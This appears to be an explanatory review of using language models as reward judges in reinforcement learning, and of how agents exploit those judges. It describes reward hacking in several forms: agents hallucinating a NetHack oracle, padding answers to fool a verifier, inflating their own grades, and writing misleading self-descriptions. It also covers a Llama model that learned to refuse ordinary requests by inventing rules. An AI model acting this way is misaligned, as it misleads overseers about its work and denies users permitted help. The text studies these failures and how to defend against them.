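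Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing higher than equally good writing by others. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve their high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted reference score from the judge's score for its own answer. If the judge gives its own answer an 8 and the reference score is 6, the difference is 2. But a judge that gives everyone 2 points too many would show the same difference. *Play Favorites* (2025) addresses this with a regression that accounts for systematic differences between judges, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality.

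Language models can rate their own answers too generously or too harshly. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't fully remove the bias, because large models tend to favor their own answers even when the answers are anonymous.

These studies measured ratings rather than the behavior of trained agents, and self-preference may matter less in training than in a comparison between models. In GRPO, subtracting the group's average removes any bonus that the judge adds equally to all of an agent's attempts. The bonus does harm only if some attempts resemble the judge's own style more than others, because training then favors that style. This problem doesn't arise for an agent that plays NetHack, because it writes no text.

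### Freedom or love

A reward model can inherit values as well as tastes in style. Developers make many chatbot reward models by training a copy of a language model on people's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

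Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom". For questions about something good, models based on Llama tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, and models based on Gemma words about relationships. For questions about something bad, such as "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed. These differences were medium-sized, and they also appeared in the original language models before those models were turned into reward models.

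To test whether more data removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then held steady. It took roughly 100,000 or more to largely close it. Even then, a gap remained between models based on Qwen and the other two. Another group's Llama and Gemma models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model, which may explain why the gap persisted.

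Motif's reward model is a small network trained from scratch, so it can't inherit values from pretrained weights, but it can still learn them from the judge's labels. More labels wouldn't remove those values, since 500,000 labels from a Llama judge would only make the model reproduce Llama's leanings more accurately.

Christian and colleagues scored words and didn't train agents, so their experiments don't show how a judge's values would affect an agent's behavior. A judge that values achievement over relationships could plausibly favor harder bargaining in Sotopia, where the reward has to balance the two. Such leanings probably matter less in NetHack, where the judge compares things like a newt and a staircase.

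### Removing a bias

Judging each pair in both orders removes a constant preference for one position but does nothing about length or values.

Using several judges helps when their biases differ. A Llama judge and a Gemma judge might partly balance each other on freedom and love. But if ten judges all score long emails 0.2 too high, their average will also be 0.2 too high. Comparing judges with one another, as *UDA* does, can't reveal a bias they share.

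Explicit definitions work best for assumptions that someone can put into words. A user can tell the judge that the vase belongs on the table, or that length doesn't matter. The results from Baba Is You suggest checking whether the judge follows an unusual rule, and writing the rule as code if it doesn't.

Calibration compares the judge's scores with the user's own. If the user scores 50 short and 50 long emails without error, the estimate of the judge's bonus for long emails has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.1. If the designer subtracts this estimate from the score of every long email, short emails correctly come out ahead about 84% of the time. With 200 emails of each kind, this rises to 98%. Correcting even one simple bias can therefore take hundreds of human labels. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* puts the cost of human annotation for its scoring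 stage at $5,000 to $7,500, compared with about $78 for language models. Calibration also corrects only for features that someone thought to measure.

### Which assumptions should stay?

Much of this "bias" is arguably the reason to use a language model as the judge. ELLM works because Codex's output reflects the assumption that trees can be chopped but not drunk. A judge without such assumptions would give an opening door no higher a reward than a wall, and the agent would go back to taking millions of random actions.

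Experience can correct a language model's assumptions about how the world works. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) has a language model propose the rules of a small grid world, then revises them using recorded play and further interaction. In a world with lava, the first proposal alone won 8% of games, and the full method won 83%. In three runs, however, further play added a wrong rule to a world model that had been exact.

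Experience can't correct an assumption about what the user wants in the same way. An agent can't learn by playing whether killing the pet is acceptable to the user, and judging by the game's score, it seems to be. Unless the user specifies this, the reward will reflect the judge's assumption by default.

Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy under the environment reward unchanged, treats the two kinds of assumption differently. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* points out that rewards like those from *Eureka* lack this guarantee, so bad output from the language model can change which policy is best. It recommends that designers use shaping or justify doing without it. NetHack's pet illustrates one reason to do without it. If killing the pet is part of the best policy under the game's score, it remains so under shaping, however much the judge disapproves.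 Shaping stops the judge's good values, as well as its bad ones, from changing which policy is best.

Asking users doesn't help when they share the judge's mistake. Dubey and colleagues also built a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards in hidden places. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A judge calibrated on those players' labels would probably have sent the agent straight to the princess.

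## How do agents exploit rewards that come from a language model?

A judge's biases exist before training starts. They turn into exploits when training changes the agent's behavior to take advantage of them. But an agent can also exploit other parts of the system that produces the reward:

- The environment's success check: a program declares the task complete when it isn't. The judge plays no part in this mistake.
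- The record: the judge receives text or images that misrepresent what happened.
- The judge itself: the record contains what the judge needs, but the judge still gives the wrong verdict.

The distinction matters for repairs, since a better language model does nothing about a faulty success check.

### An oracle that wasn't there

Motif's agents succeeded in NetHack's oracle task about 30% of the time. But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agents played, they saw that the agents almost never went past the first level, though the oracle lives deeper. A successful game went like this:

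1. The agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the yellow mold and ate the corpse. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters in the form of other characters, and the forms keep changing.
3. It found another monster and stayed near it without fighting, even if the monster attacked.
4. If the agent survived until the monster happened to look like the oracle, the program declared the task complete.

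The program checks only whether a character near the agent looks like the oracle, so a hallucinated oracle counts.

Neither reward produced this behavior by itself. An agent trained only on the environment reward, which is 50 points for finding the oracle, never earned it even once, so it had nothing to learn from. Motif's reward taught agents to stay alive and kill monsters, and two of the messages it ranked highest offered the player a corpse to eat. That may be how the agents came to eat a yellow mold in the first place, although the study didn't test this. The combined reward was

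0.1 × r_int + 10 × r

where r_int is Motif's reward and r is the environment reward. A message one standard deviation above the average adds 0.1 the first time it appears, and an oracle, real or hallucinated, adds 500. After one lucky hallucination, training therefore strongly reinforced whatever had led to it.

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that are harmless separately lead to unwanted behavior when an agent maximizes their sum. Another possible explanation is that the success check was broken and Motif made the agents good enough to discover the flaw. *AI Finds A Way* leans toward this explanation and warns that better exploration may uncover flaws that weaker methods missed. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different precautions. Developers can repair a broken check before training, but they may discover a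 harmful combination only by training an agent on both rewards.

### What the 30% measures

What agents learn depends on the wording of the judge's prompt as well as the flaw in the check. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning, then trained new agents with the same faulty check. These agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The new wording had changed some of the judge's preferences, which changed the reward model, so the agents learned a different strategy. Someone reading the two prompts could not have told which one led to the exploit.

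The Motif paper also corrects the task so that success counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, but less often than before. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone did only slightly better than agents trained with other methods.

The 30% is therefore the rate at which agents satisfied the program, and it greatly overstates how often they found the oracle. Motif did make progress on the intended task, but the evidence for this comes from the corrected task and the reworded prompt. Later comparisons on the original task have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agents can solve it by reward hacking and include it for completeness. A larger judge led to more consistent success, but it may have made agents more consistent at the hallucination trick rather than at the descent.

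*AI Finds A Way* describes a similar exploit by an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, with rewards from a program rather than a language model. The agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The program rewarded the agent for the item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else, so it never got as far as a pickaxe. A version that had learned only from the opening minutes of human games, in which players craft their first tools properly, avoided this problem. Once an agent regularly reaches the more valuable items, using the glitch loses it more reward than it gains. The oracle task had no later step that required having met the real oracle, so the exploit didn't lead to any such loss.

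Sometimes the environment contains the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early test runs in which agents could read folders that still held the results of previous evaluations.

### When the record misleads the judge

Agents that write text can describe their own work falsely. *AI Finds A Way* gives the example of ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The system tries to collect puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In one experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the collection looked varied when it wasn't.

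The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeling model. The model could already read the code, so a more careful one might not have needed the fix. Still, removing an agent's claims takes little effort and can help even a weak judge, provided the rest of the record shows what happened. Some systems for judging computer-use agents also remove these claims.

An agent that can't write may still produce misleading captions through its actions, as ELLM's Crafter agents did when they earned rewards for "mining" grass. Even a stronger language model could not have told from those captions that nothing had happened.

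### Overwhelming the judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, describes a clear case of an agent exploiting the judge itself. The tasks take place in a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, messages and shopping. A verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference solution. Details such as which email the agent replied to must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text, such as the content of a message, is equivalent to the reference.

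An agent trained with an early version of the verifier as its reward learned to fill its answers with text that looked like computer code. The text grew more complex during training, until the language model judge accepted wrong answers. This happened on search tasks, where the agent looks up information and then sends the user one message. The verifier examines only that message, so the reward depends almost entirely on the language model judge. Adding a task-independent check on the answer's style stopped the exploit in later experiments.

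A robot can exploit a judge's errors without using text to confuse it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on an assembly task with a vision-language model as the judge. The judge often reported success too early. The agent's reward rose throughout training, but the agent never completed the task.

### Which weakness does an agent find first?

Real judges have many biases at once, and researchers usually lack a true measure of quality, so it is hard to tell when an exploit begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave a judge a known weakness. One language model scores an answer against a rubric, and another looks for a single irrelevant feature, such as favored words, a certain layout or self-praise. The reward is

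r = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The model in training receives only the sum, but the researchers can track both parts.

One study tested four features on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task set, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On the instruction-following tasks, the exploit began at about step 116 for favored words, step 301 for layout and step 478 for self-praise.

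The difference seems to depend on how often the feature appears in good answers compared with poor ones. Wang and colleagues measured this in answers from the first 60 steps by dividing the odds of finding the feature in a good answer by the odds for a poor one. The ratio was 1.09 for favored words, 0.86 for layout and 0.53 for self-praise. When a feature is common in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, so the model soon produces it more often. This explanation fits the data from both sets of tasks, though six runs can't rule out others.

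Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict the first exploit before training. They worked with mathematics problems for which a judge compares each answer with a reference. Some judges accept answers with no mathematical content at all, such as a stray symbol or a bare assertion of being correct. The researchers measured how often the starting model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. The expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is

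exposure = N × p × FP

where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers with the pattern, and FP is the judge's false positive rate for that pattern. Suppose N is 256. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6 rewards per step. One that fools the judge 95% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about 1, so the model should exploit the other pattern first.

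In all 12 main runs in which an exploit took hold, the first exploit was the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that most often fooled the judge came first in only 6 of those runs. This is direct evidence that testing the judge alone isn't enough, because the risk also depends on what the agent tends to do.

All 12 runs used hard problems. Under GRPO, a reward is worth more when it is rare within its group. In groups of eight, if the judge accepts a share q of the answers, the advantage of an accepted one is

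A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%. On a problem the model can't solve, an exploit may be the only answer that receives any reward.

The study's setup was quite artificial. The starting model almost never produced the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its training data. Without this addition, no exploit appeared within 300 steps. The model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might invent patterns that aren't on the list.

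### Do stronger judges remove the problem or move it?

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled test of whether judges that reason before answering are harder to exploit. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Smaller judges learned to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9 for answers to everyday requests, some by scoring immediately and others by writing out their reasoning first. Liu, Yu and colleagues then trained three language models on the smaller judges' rewards and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

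| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
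| 8 billion parameters, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. It is a poor guide to what happens in training, since judges with almost the same agreement led to opposite results. Judges that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though larger ones generally delayed it. The trained models got almost the highest possible scores from these judges while their scores from the gold standard kept falling.

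Reasoning judges only appeared to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add a favorable assessment of its own refusal. All of the roughly 100 answers they inspected followed this strategy. The gold-standard judge gave such answers high scores, even after several rewrites of its prompt intended to prevent this.

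The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the Llama model beat the reference model about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5. The Llama model scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39%, and the other two trained models didn't match its benchmark results. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are no longer recent, and this particular strategy may not work on newer judges.

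The reasoning judges probably blocked the easy exploits, so training continued until the model found one that also fooled stronger judges. This would explain why scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped. The gold standard was also a language model, so a small judge that copied its reasoning well may have copied its weaknesses too.

This evidence comes from text generation, but a computer-use agent can also write to its judge, through its final report and any text it types that appears in a screenshot. A judge that inspects a database gives the agent less opportunity to do so.

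Some stronger judges close known loopholes. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted one of the 14 patterns on 1.5% of problems and the others on at most 0.4%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all of them but accepted one on 85% of problems. An agent can exploit a single weakness like this if it often produces the pattern. A judge with higher overall accuracy can also be exploited more often. In the same experiments, agents exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

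Stronger judges remove some exploits, but those that remain can be harder to notice. An exploit that works only on a weak judge shows up as falling scores from another judge, but the Llama model's exploit raised the scores from both judges.

### Testing the judge before training

Fuzzing is a standard way to find software bugs by feeding a program many deliberately odd inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to programs that check answers in mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. The method generates various kinds of wrong answers, runs a loose and a strict version of the checker on each, and records where the two versions disagree. An answer that only the loose version accepts points to a possible exploit.

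Ray's loose checkers, which deliberately contained bugs, accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 23%, and a stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero on the test cases. Without such fixes, a random search through prepared answers found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials.

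Strict checks can reject good work written in an unexpected format. When Ray replaced a mathematics checker with a stricter one, false positives fell from 10 out of 60 to none, but the share of answers the checker could read fell from 90% to 76%. The stricter checker didn't reject any correct answers in this small test, but it could if the answers came in a wider range of formats.

These were rule-based programs, but a language model has no strict version to compare it with. Froger and colleagues instead start from correct solutions and make some changes that keep them correct and others that break them, so they know the right verdict in advance. On a separate set of 450 hand-labeled attempts, a language model judging alone had a precision of 0.53, compared with 0.99 for their full verifier. Using exact checks for everything that doesn't need interpretation gives the language model fewer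 chances to be wrong.

Neither kind of test covers an exploit that nobody thought of. Lyu and colleagues multiply a judge's error rate on each pattern by how often the agent uses that pattern. This helps to rank known weaknesses, but it predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, the agent later switched to a pattern that fooled the judge more often. When the researchers added a rule to block the pattern the agent had settled on, the agent exploited another one, and the rule delayed the first exploit by only 10 to 20 steps. Gaia2's style check may have worked better because it ruled out a whole class of answers instead of one pattern.

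### Catching exploits during training

A held-out judge, one that grades the agent but never supplies its reward, can reveal exploits that work on only one judge, provided it makes different mistakes from the training judge. After Wang and colleagues' model learned to praise itself, it scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the added weakness. But on Arena-Hard it scored 10.5 and the other model 8.5, so someone relying on Arena-Hard alone would have preferred the model that had learned the exploit.

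The held-out judge also needs testing on new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. In the same system, an automatic prompt optimizer raised scores by packing explanations with terms the judge rewarded.

Having a judge compare responses instead of scoring them can make it harder to fool, but agents can still exploit it. *AI Finds A Way* describes Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for prompts that make chatbots respond unsafely. It also found prompts that made the evaluator mistake safe responses for unsafe ones, and a judge that compared responses was harder to fool. In Liu and colleagues' study, though, a Llama model trained on a reasoning judge's comparisons learned another exploit and scored 86% on Arena-Hard's hard prompts.

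Evidence from the environment is harder to fake than a written claim, as long as the agent doesn't control which evidence the judge receives. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes SmartSnap, which trains agents to complete a task and pick out screenshots as proof. The judge then doesn't have to read the whole record, but an agent could learn to leave out the screenshot that shows a mistake. The survey lists keeping judges reliable through long training as an open problem.

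Another defense is to require the judge to be more confident before giving a reward. The robot-learning method in *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. On 40 hand-labeled attempts, this substantially reduced false positives. The threshold works when the judge is uncertain about the verdicts it gets wrong, but it wouldn't stop an agent that had learned to make the judge confident in a wrong verdict.

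Designers can also limit how far training moves the agent from its original behavior. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

r − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before training, KL measures how much their choices differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried this penalty with judges that didn't reason, and it didn't prevent reward hacking. Stopping training early can work if someone knows when to stop. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, exploits began between steps 68 and 478, so no fixed number of steps would have suited every run.

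People can also read a sample of the attempts that earned the highest rewards. That is how researchers discovered the hallucinating NetHack agents and the Llama model that refused ordinary requests. If an exploit accounts for 3% of the high-reward attempts, a random sample of 100 of them has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of including at least one example. The reader still has to recognize the exploit, which is easier when a model refuses to write an essay than when the exploit is somewhere in thousands of turns of NetHack.

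## What happens when the agent and its judge influence each other?

A judge evaluates only what the agent does. When a NetHack agent learns to go down the stairs, the judge starts getting messages from deeper levels, and its judgments of them determine what the agent learns next. In some systems, developers also retrain the judge on the results. Each round of training can correct an error or make it more common.

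### Four arrangements

Systems differ in what changes while the agent trains:

- Frozen judge: only the agent changes. Motif is the extreme case, because its judge finishes before the agent starts. A judge that grades a computer-use agent during training is also frozen, but it keeps getting new attempts.
- Frozen judge with a reward model updated online: the language model stays the same, but the smaller network keeps learning from its labels of the agent's latest experience, as in Zheng and colleagues' ONI.
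- Judge trained alongside the agent: developers also update the judge, using attempts by the current agent.
- One model in both roles: a language model judges its own behavior. Every update to the agent then changes the judge too, unless a frozen copy does the judging.

Updating the reward model online with fresh labels from the judge helps only when the reward model is wrong because the agent's behavior is new to it. If the judge is wrong about that behavior, the reward model learns the same mistake from the new labels.

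### Why old labels stopped working in NetHack

When Klissarov and colleagues replaced Motif's count term with a judge that ranked repetitive sequences lower, the agents did well only if the judge's preferences came from the training run itself. With preferences collected beforehand, performance collapsed. (The version of the judge's prompt in the paper's appendix has no wording about repetition, so the exact instruction is unclear.)

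Labels collected before training cover the behavior of the recorded agents. Suppose a reward model wrongly favors sequences in which the agent keeps opening and closing the same door, and 1% of the recorded sequences show this behavior. If the reward model is right about everything else, its accuracy on the recordings is 99%. But an agent trained on this reward will open and close the door more often. Once half of its sequences show this behavior, the reward model is right only half the time. If the judge were still labeling, it would receive many of these sequences and rank them low, and the reward model would learn to do the same.

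Klissarov and colleagues likewise suspect that the agent's policy changed too often for the old labels to remain useful. Errors in the reward matter only in situations the agent reaches, and it tends to reach those where the reward is too high. Recordings of other agents may contain few such situations.

Motif's labels were just as old, but its agents did well, probably because the count term responds to what the agent is doing now, even though the rest of the reward is fixed.

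The reward model also needed a record of past observations. A reward that depends only on the current observation gives "The door opens." the same value the first time and the hundredth, so no set of labels can make it discourage repetition. In a separate test, Klissarov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 500-frame video of an agent exploring one part of a maze, along with single frames from a second exploration. The model correctly identified an area that the video didn't cover. A judge with a long enough record might recognize novelty without a counter, but Klissarov and colleagues didn't train an agent this way.

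### How imitation spreads a rare exploit

Using a judge only to filter attempts keeps the agent from adapting to the judge's mistakes, but this protection lasts only one round. If the agent imitates the accepted attempts and then makes new ones, even a small error by the judge can build up over repeated rounds.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's attempts succeed and the judge accepts 83% of them. Another 2% use an exploit, such as claiming to have bought something that is still in the cart, and the judge accepts 95% of those. The remaining 68% are ordinary failures, which the judge accepts 15% of the time. After each round, the agent produces each kind of attempt as often as it appeared among the accepted ones. After n rounds, the ratio of exploits to successes is

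(0.02 / 0.30) × (0.95 / 0.83)ⁿ

This rises from 0.07 to 0.26 in ten rounds.

| Rounds of imitation | Real successes | Exploits | Ordinary failures | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 68% | 37% |
| 3 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 85% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 89% |
| 30 | 21% | 79% | 0% | 93% |

The filter works very well for three rounds because it removes most of the ordinary failures. After that, mostly successes and exploits remain, and the judge accepts exploits slightly more often than successes. Real success then declines while the acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who tracks only the acceptance rate would think the agent was still improving.

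The numbers are invented, and the simplified calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that the agent never finds a new behavior. In this example, the exploit spreads even though the judge never changes and the agent never searches for a weakness.

### Web agents that make their own training data

In *NNetNav*, Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran one round of such a loop on websites, using one language model, prompted differently for each role. The model first explores a site as an imagined user. Every four actions, it uses summaries of how the pages changed to write an instruction that would explain the actions so far. It then judges whether the changes fit the instruction. If they don't, the exploration ends. If they do, the software saves the instruction and the actions as a training example, and the model continues for up to 40 actions. Afterward, the model chooses a better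 action for each saved page, because exploring a site is rarely the best way to carry out an instruction.

NNetNav starts from the agent's actions, which avoids inventing tasks that the site doesn't support but bases the standard of success on whatever the agent happened to do. In AgentRewardBench's later test, only about half the attempts that NNetNav's judging method accepted were real successes.

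The examples were still useful. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in every role, the method produced more than 10,000 examples from 20 websites. Training the 8-billion-parameter version on the examples from WebArena's sites raised its success rate on WebArena from 1.0% to 16.3%. Without the larger model, the 8-billion-parameter version filled every role itself and produced 302 examples, and training on them raised its success rate from 1.0% to 5.3%. These gains don't depend on the judge's opinion, because WebArena's own checks measured them.

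The self-trained agent's success rate rose from 3.8% to 15.4% on the shopping site and from 0% to 7.1% on the map site, but stayed at zero on the other three sites. The model may have produced too few good examples on those three to learn from. Murty and colleagues stopped after one round. In a second round, the improved agent could explore more of each site, but it would also repeat any mistakes the judge had accepted.

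### When a model's own verdicts help

A model can learn from its own judgments if it recognizes good answers more reliably than it produces them. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this on math problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. They trained the model Qwen3-1.7B using several judges, none of which had the correct answers.

| Judge | Size of the judge | Average on five competition benchmarks |
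|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 35.7% |
| Best conventional reward model | 7 billion | 36.1% |
| Copy of the model in training | 1.7 billion | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, trained on the smaller model's answers | 32 billion | 43.4% |

The model improved when a frozen copy of itself was the judge, and it improved more than it did with some larger judges. Because the copy was frozen, the agent couldn't make it more lenient. But larger Qwen3 judges led to better results, and Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the judge should be clearly more capable than the model it trains.

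The last judge in the table was trained on answers from the model it would evaluate, a method called on-policy reward modeling. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem from the small model and had GPT-OSS-120B mark them as correct or incorrect. They then trained the judge to reproduce the marks on a balanced set of 18,774 examples. This raised the average score by 1.5 percentage points over the untrained version of the same judge, although the score fell on one of the five benchmarks. Judges trained on other models' answers did worse. As in NetHack, labels were more useful when they covered what the agent does.

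This is only the first round of co-training. Aggarwal and colleagues froze the judge before they trained the small model, so it ended up judging a different model from the one it had learned about. To continue the loop, they would have to sample new answers, mark them and update the judge again. The marks also came from a stronger model, which gave the system outside information. If a judge learned only from its own earlier verdicts, nothing would correct its mistakes.

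### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, removed the outside information. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each mathematics problem 32 times. The most common answer became the label, and the reward was

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most common one, otherwise 0

At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. At its peak, the model's accuracy on competition problems outside its training set was roughly double what it had been before training. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 hard problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the correct answers kept improving accuracy gradually.

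The reward jumped as the accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. All 32 attempts at a problem then gave the same answer, which earned the highest possible reward because the formula rewards agreement. Agreement is a sign of correctness only when the answers come from attempts to solve the problem.

Majority voting can also reinforce errors before any collapse. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but only 10 of the 32 attempts reach it, while 13 answer 12 and the rest are scattered. Training rewards the 13 wrong attempts, which makes 12 more common. The method therefore works best on problems the model already tends to get right. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the model kept improving through three passes over the data. They could pick these problems without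 knowing the answers by choosing those with the largest majorities.

Another remedy was to calculate the majority answers once, with the untrained model, and store them. Training was then much more stable, and the results were about as good. A stored label gives more protection than a frozen judge because the agent can't change the label for a fixed problem, but it can still write something that fools the judge. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to rewards that a model produces from a single view of the data. Its method gets supervision from a second view and separates the reward from the current policy.

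*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reproduced the problem on a small scale. A language model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and earned reward for agreeing with itself. In collapsed runs, it mostly gave the same letter to every question. A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented this. In some tests, however, a bonus that was large enough to prevent collapse was too small to reverse it, so it's better to add the bonus before the model collapses.

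### When the agent writes its own grade

The feedback loop is shortest when the agent judges itself and its own grade is the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had models complete a task and then grade their own work from 0 to 1. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement that produces the reward instead of doing the task.

They prove that an agent earns more reward by claiming perfect grades than by working honestly. The proof assumes that honest work earns at most r per step, where r is less than 1, and that claiming a perfect grade always earns 1. Because 1 is the maximum reward per step, an agent that always claims perfect grades gets the highest possible future reward. An agent that works honestly for one step gives up at least 1 − r, and it can't make up the loss later. This holds for any discount factor below 1.

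In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. When the model's own grade for its summaries was the reward, that grade rose to about 0.95, while measured accuracy was about 0.05. A model trained on an external score reached an accuracy of about 0.20. A third model also graded itself but was rewarded by the external score, and it still overrated its summaries by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 for the model rewarded by its own grade.

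The external score measures word overlap with a reference summary, and even good summaries often score low on it. Some of that 0.55 may come from the mismatch between the two scales. The difference between the two self-grading models is better evidence, because they used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade became the reward. The inflation was only about 0.20 in classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where the right answer is clearer. Wireheading also didn't always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the problems right.

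Few developers would let an agent set its own reward this directly, but a computer-use agent nearly does so if its judge accepts the agent's final report without checking the screen.

### Loops without retraining

A feedback loop between the agent and its judge can form even if no model's weights change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one copy of a language model revised a college application essay and another copy scored it and suggested improvements. The two copies repeated this five times for each of 23 human-written essays. Three human annotators scored each version using the same instructions as the judge.

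When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revision. The judge and the annotators agreed only on grammar and punctuation, where both saw continued improvement. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising by the end.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without the conversation that had produced it. GPT-3.5's scores then stayed close to the human ones, so poor judging ability alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap was largest when the writer and the judge had both received the same three earlier rounds. It was no longer statistically significant when one had received three rounds and the other only one. They suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring instructions in the same way.

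Both models are old, and the exact gaps may not carry over to current ones. But starting the judge in a fresh context takes almost no extra effort, and it can keep a model's earlier praise from influencing its later scores. In NetHack, however, the reward needed history to detect repetition. A reasonable compromise is to give the judge the record of what the agent did, without the judge's earlier opinions or the agent's explanations.

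Outside feedback can mislead even newer models when it is wrong. *COBALT* (2026) gave language models incorrect test cases while they revised their programs. The models could edit only their code, not the tests, and even the latest ones often changed their code to satisfy the wrong tests.

### What breaks a loop?

Fresh human labels help most when people label the current agent's attempts. In the imitation example, 100 random attempts taken at the start would contain about 2 exploits, and 100 taken after the tenth round would contain about 20. Suppose developers use labels for the later attempts to retrain the judge until it accepts only 40% of exploits but still accepts 83% of successes. Each round then multiplies the ratio of exploits to successes by 0.40 / 0.83, or 0.48, and two rounds bring it from 0.26 back to 0.06. A real agent may recover more slowly, especially if it has almost stopped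 producing successes.

Developers can also use labels to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and used the correct answers to these only to track accuracy. This was enough to stop training close to peak accuracy, which came at about the same step on all of their test sets.

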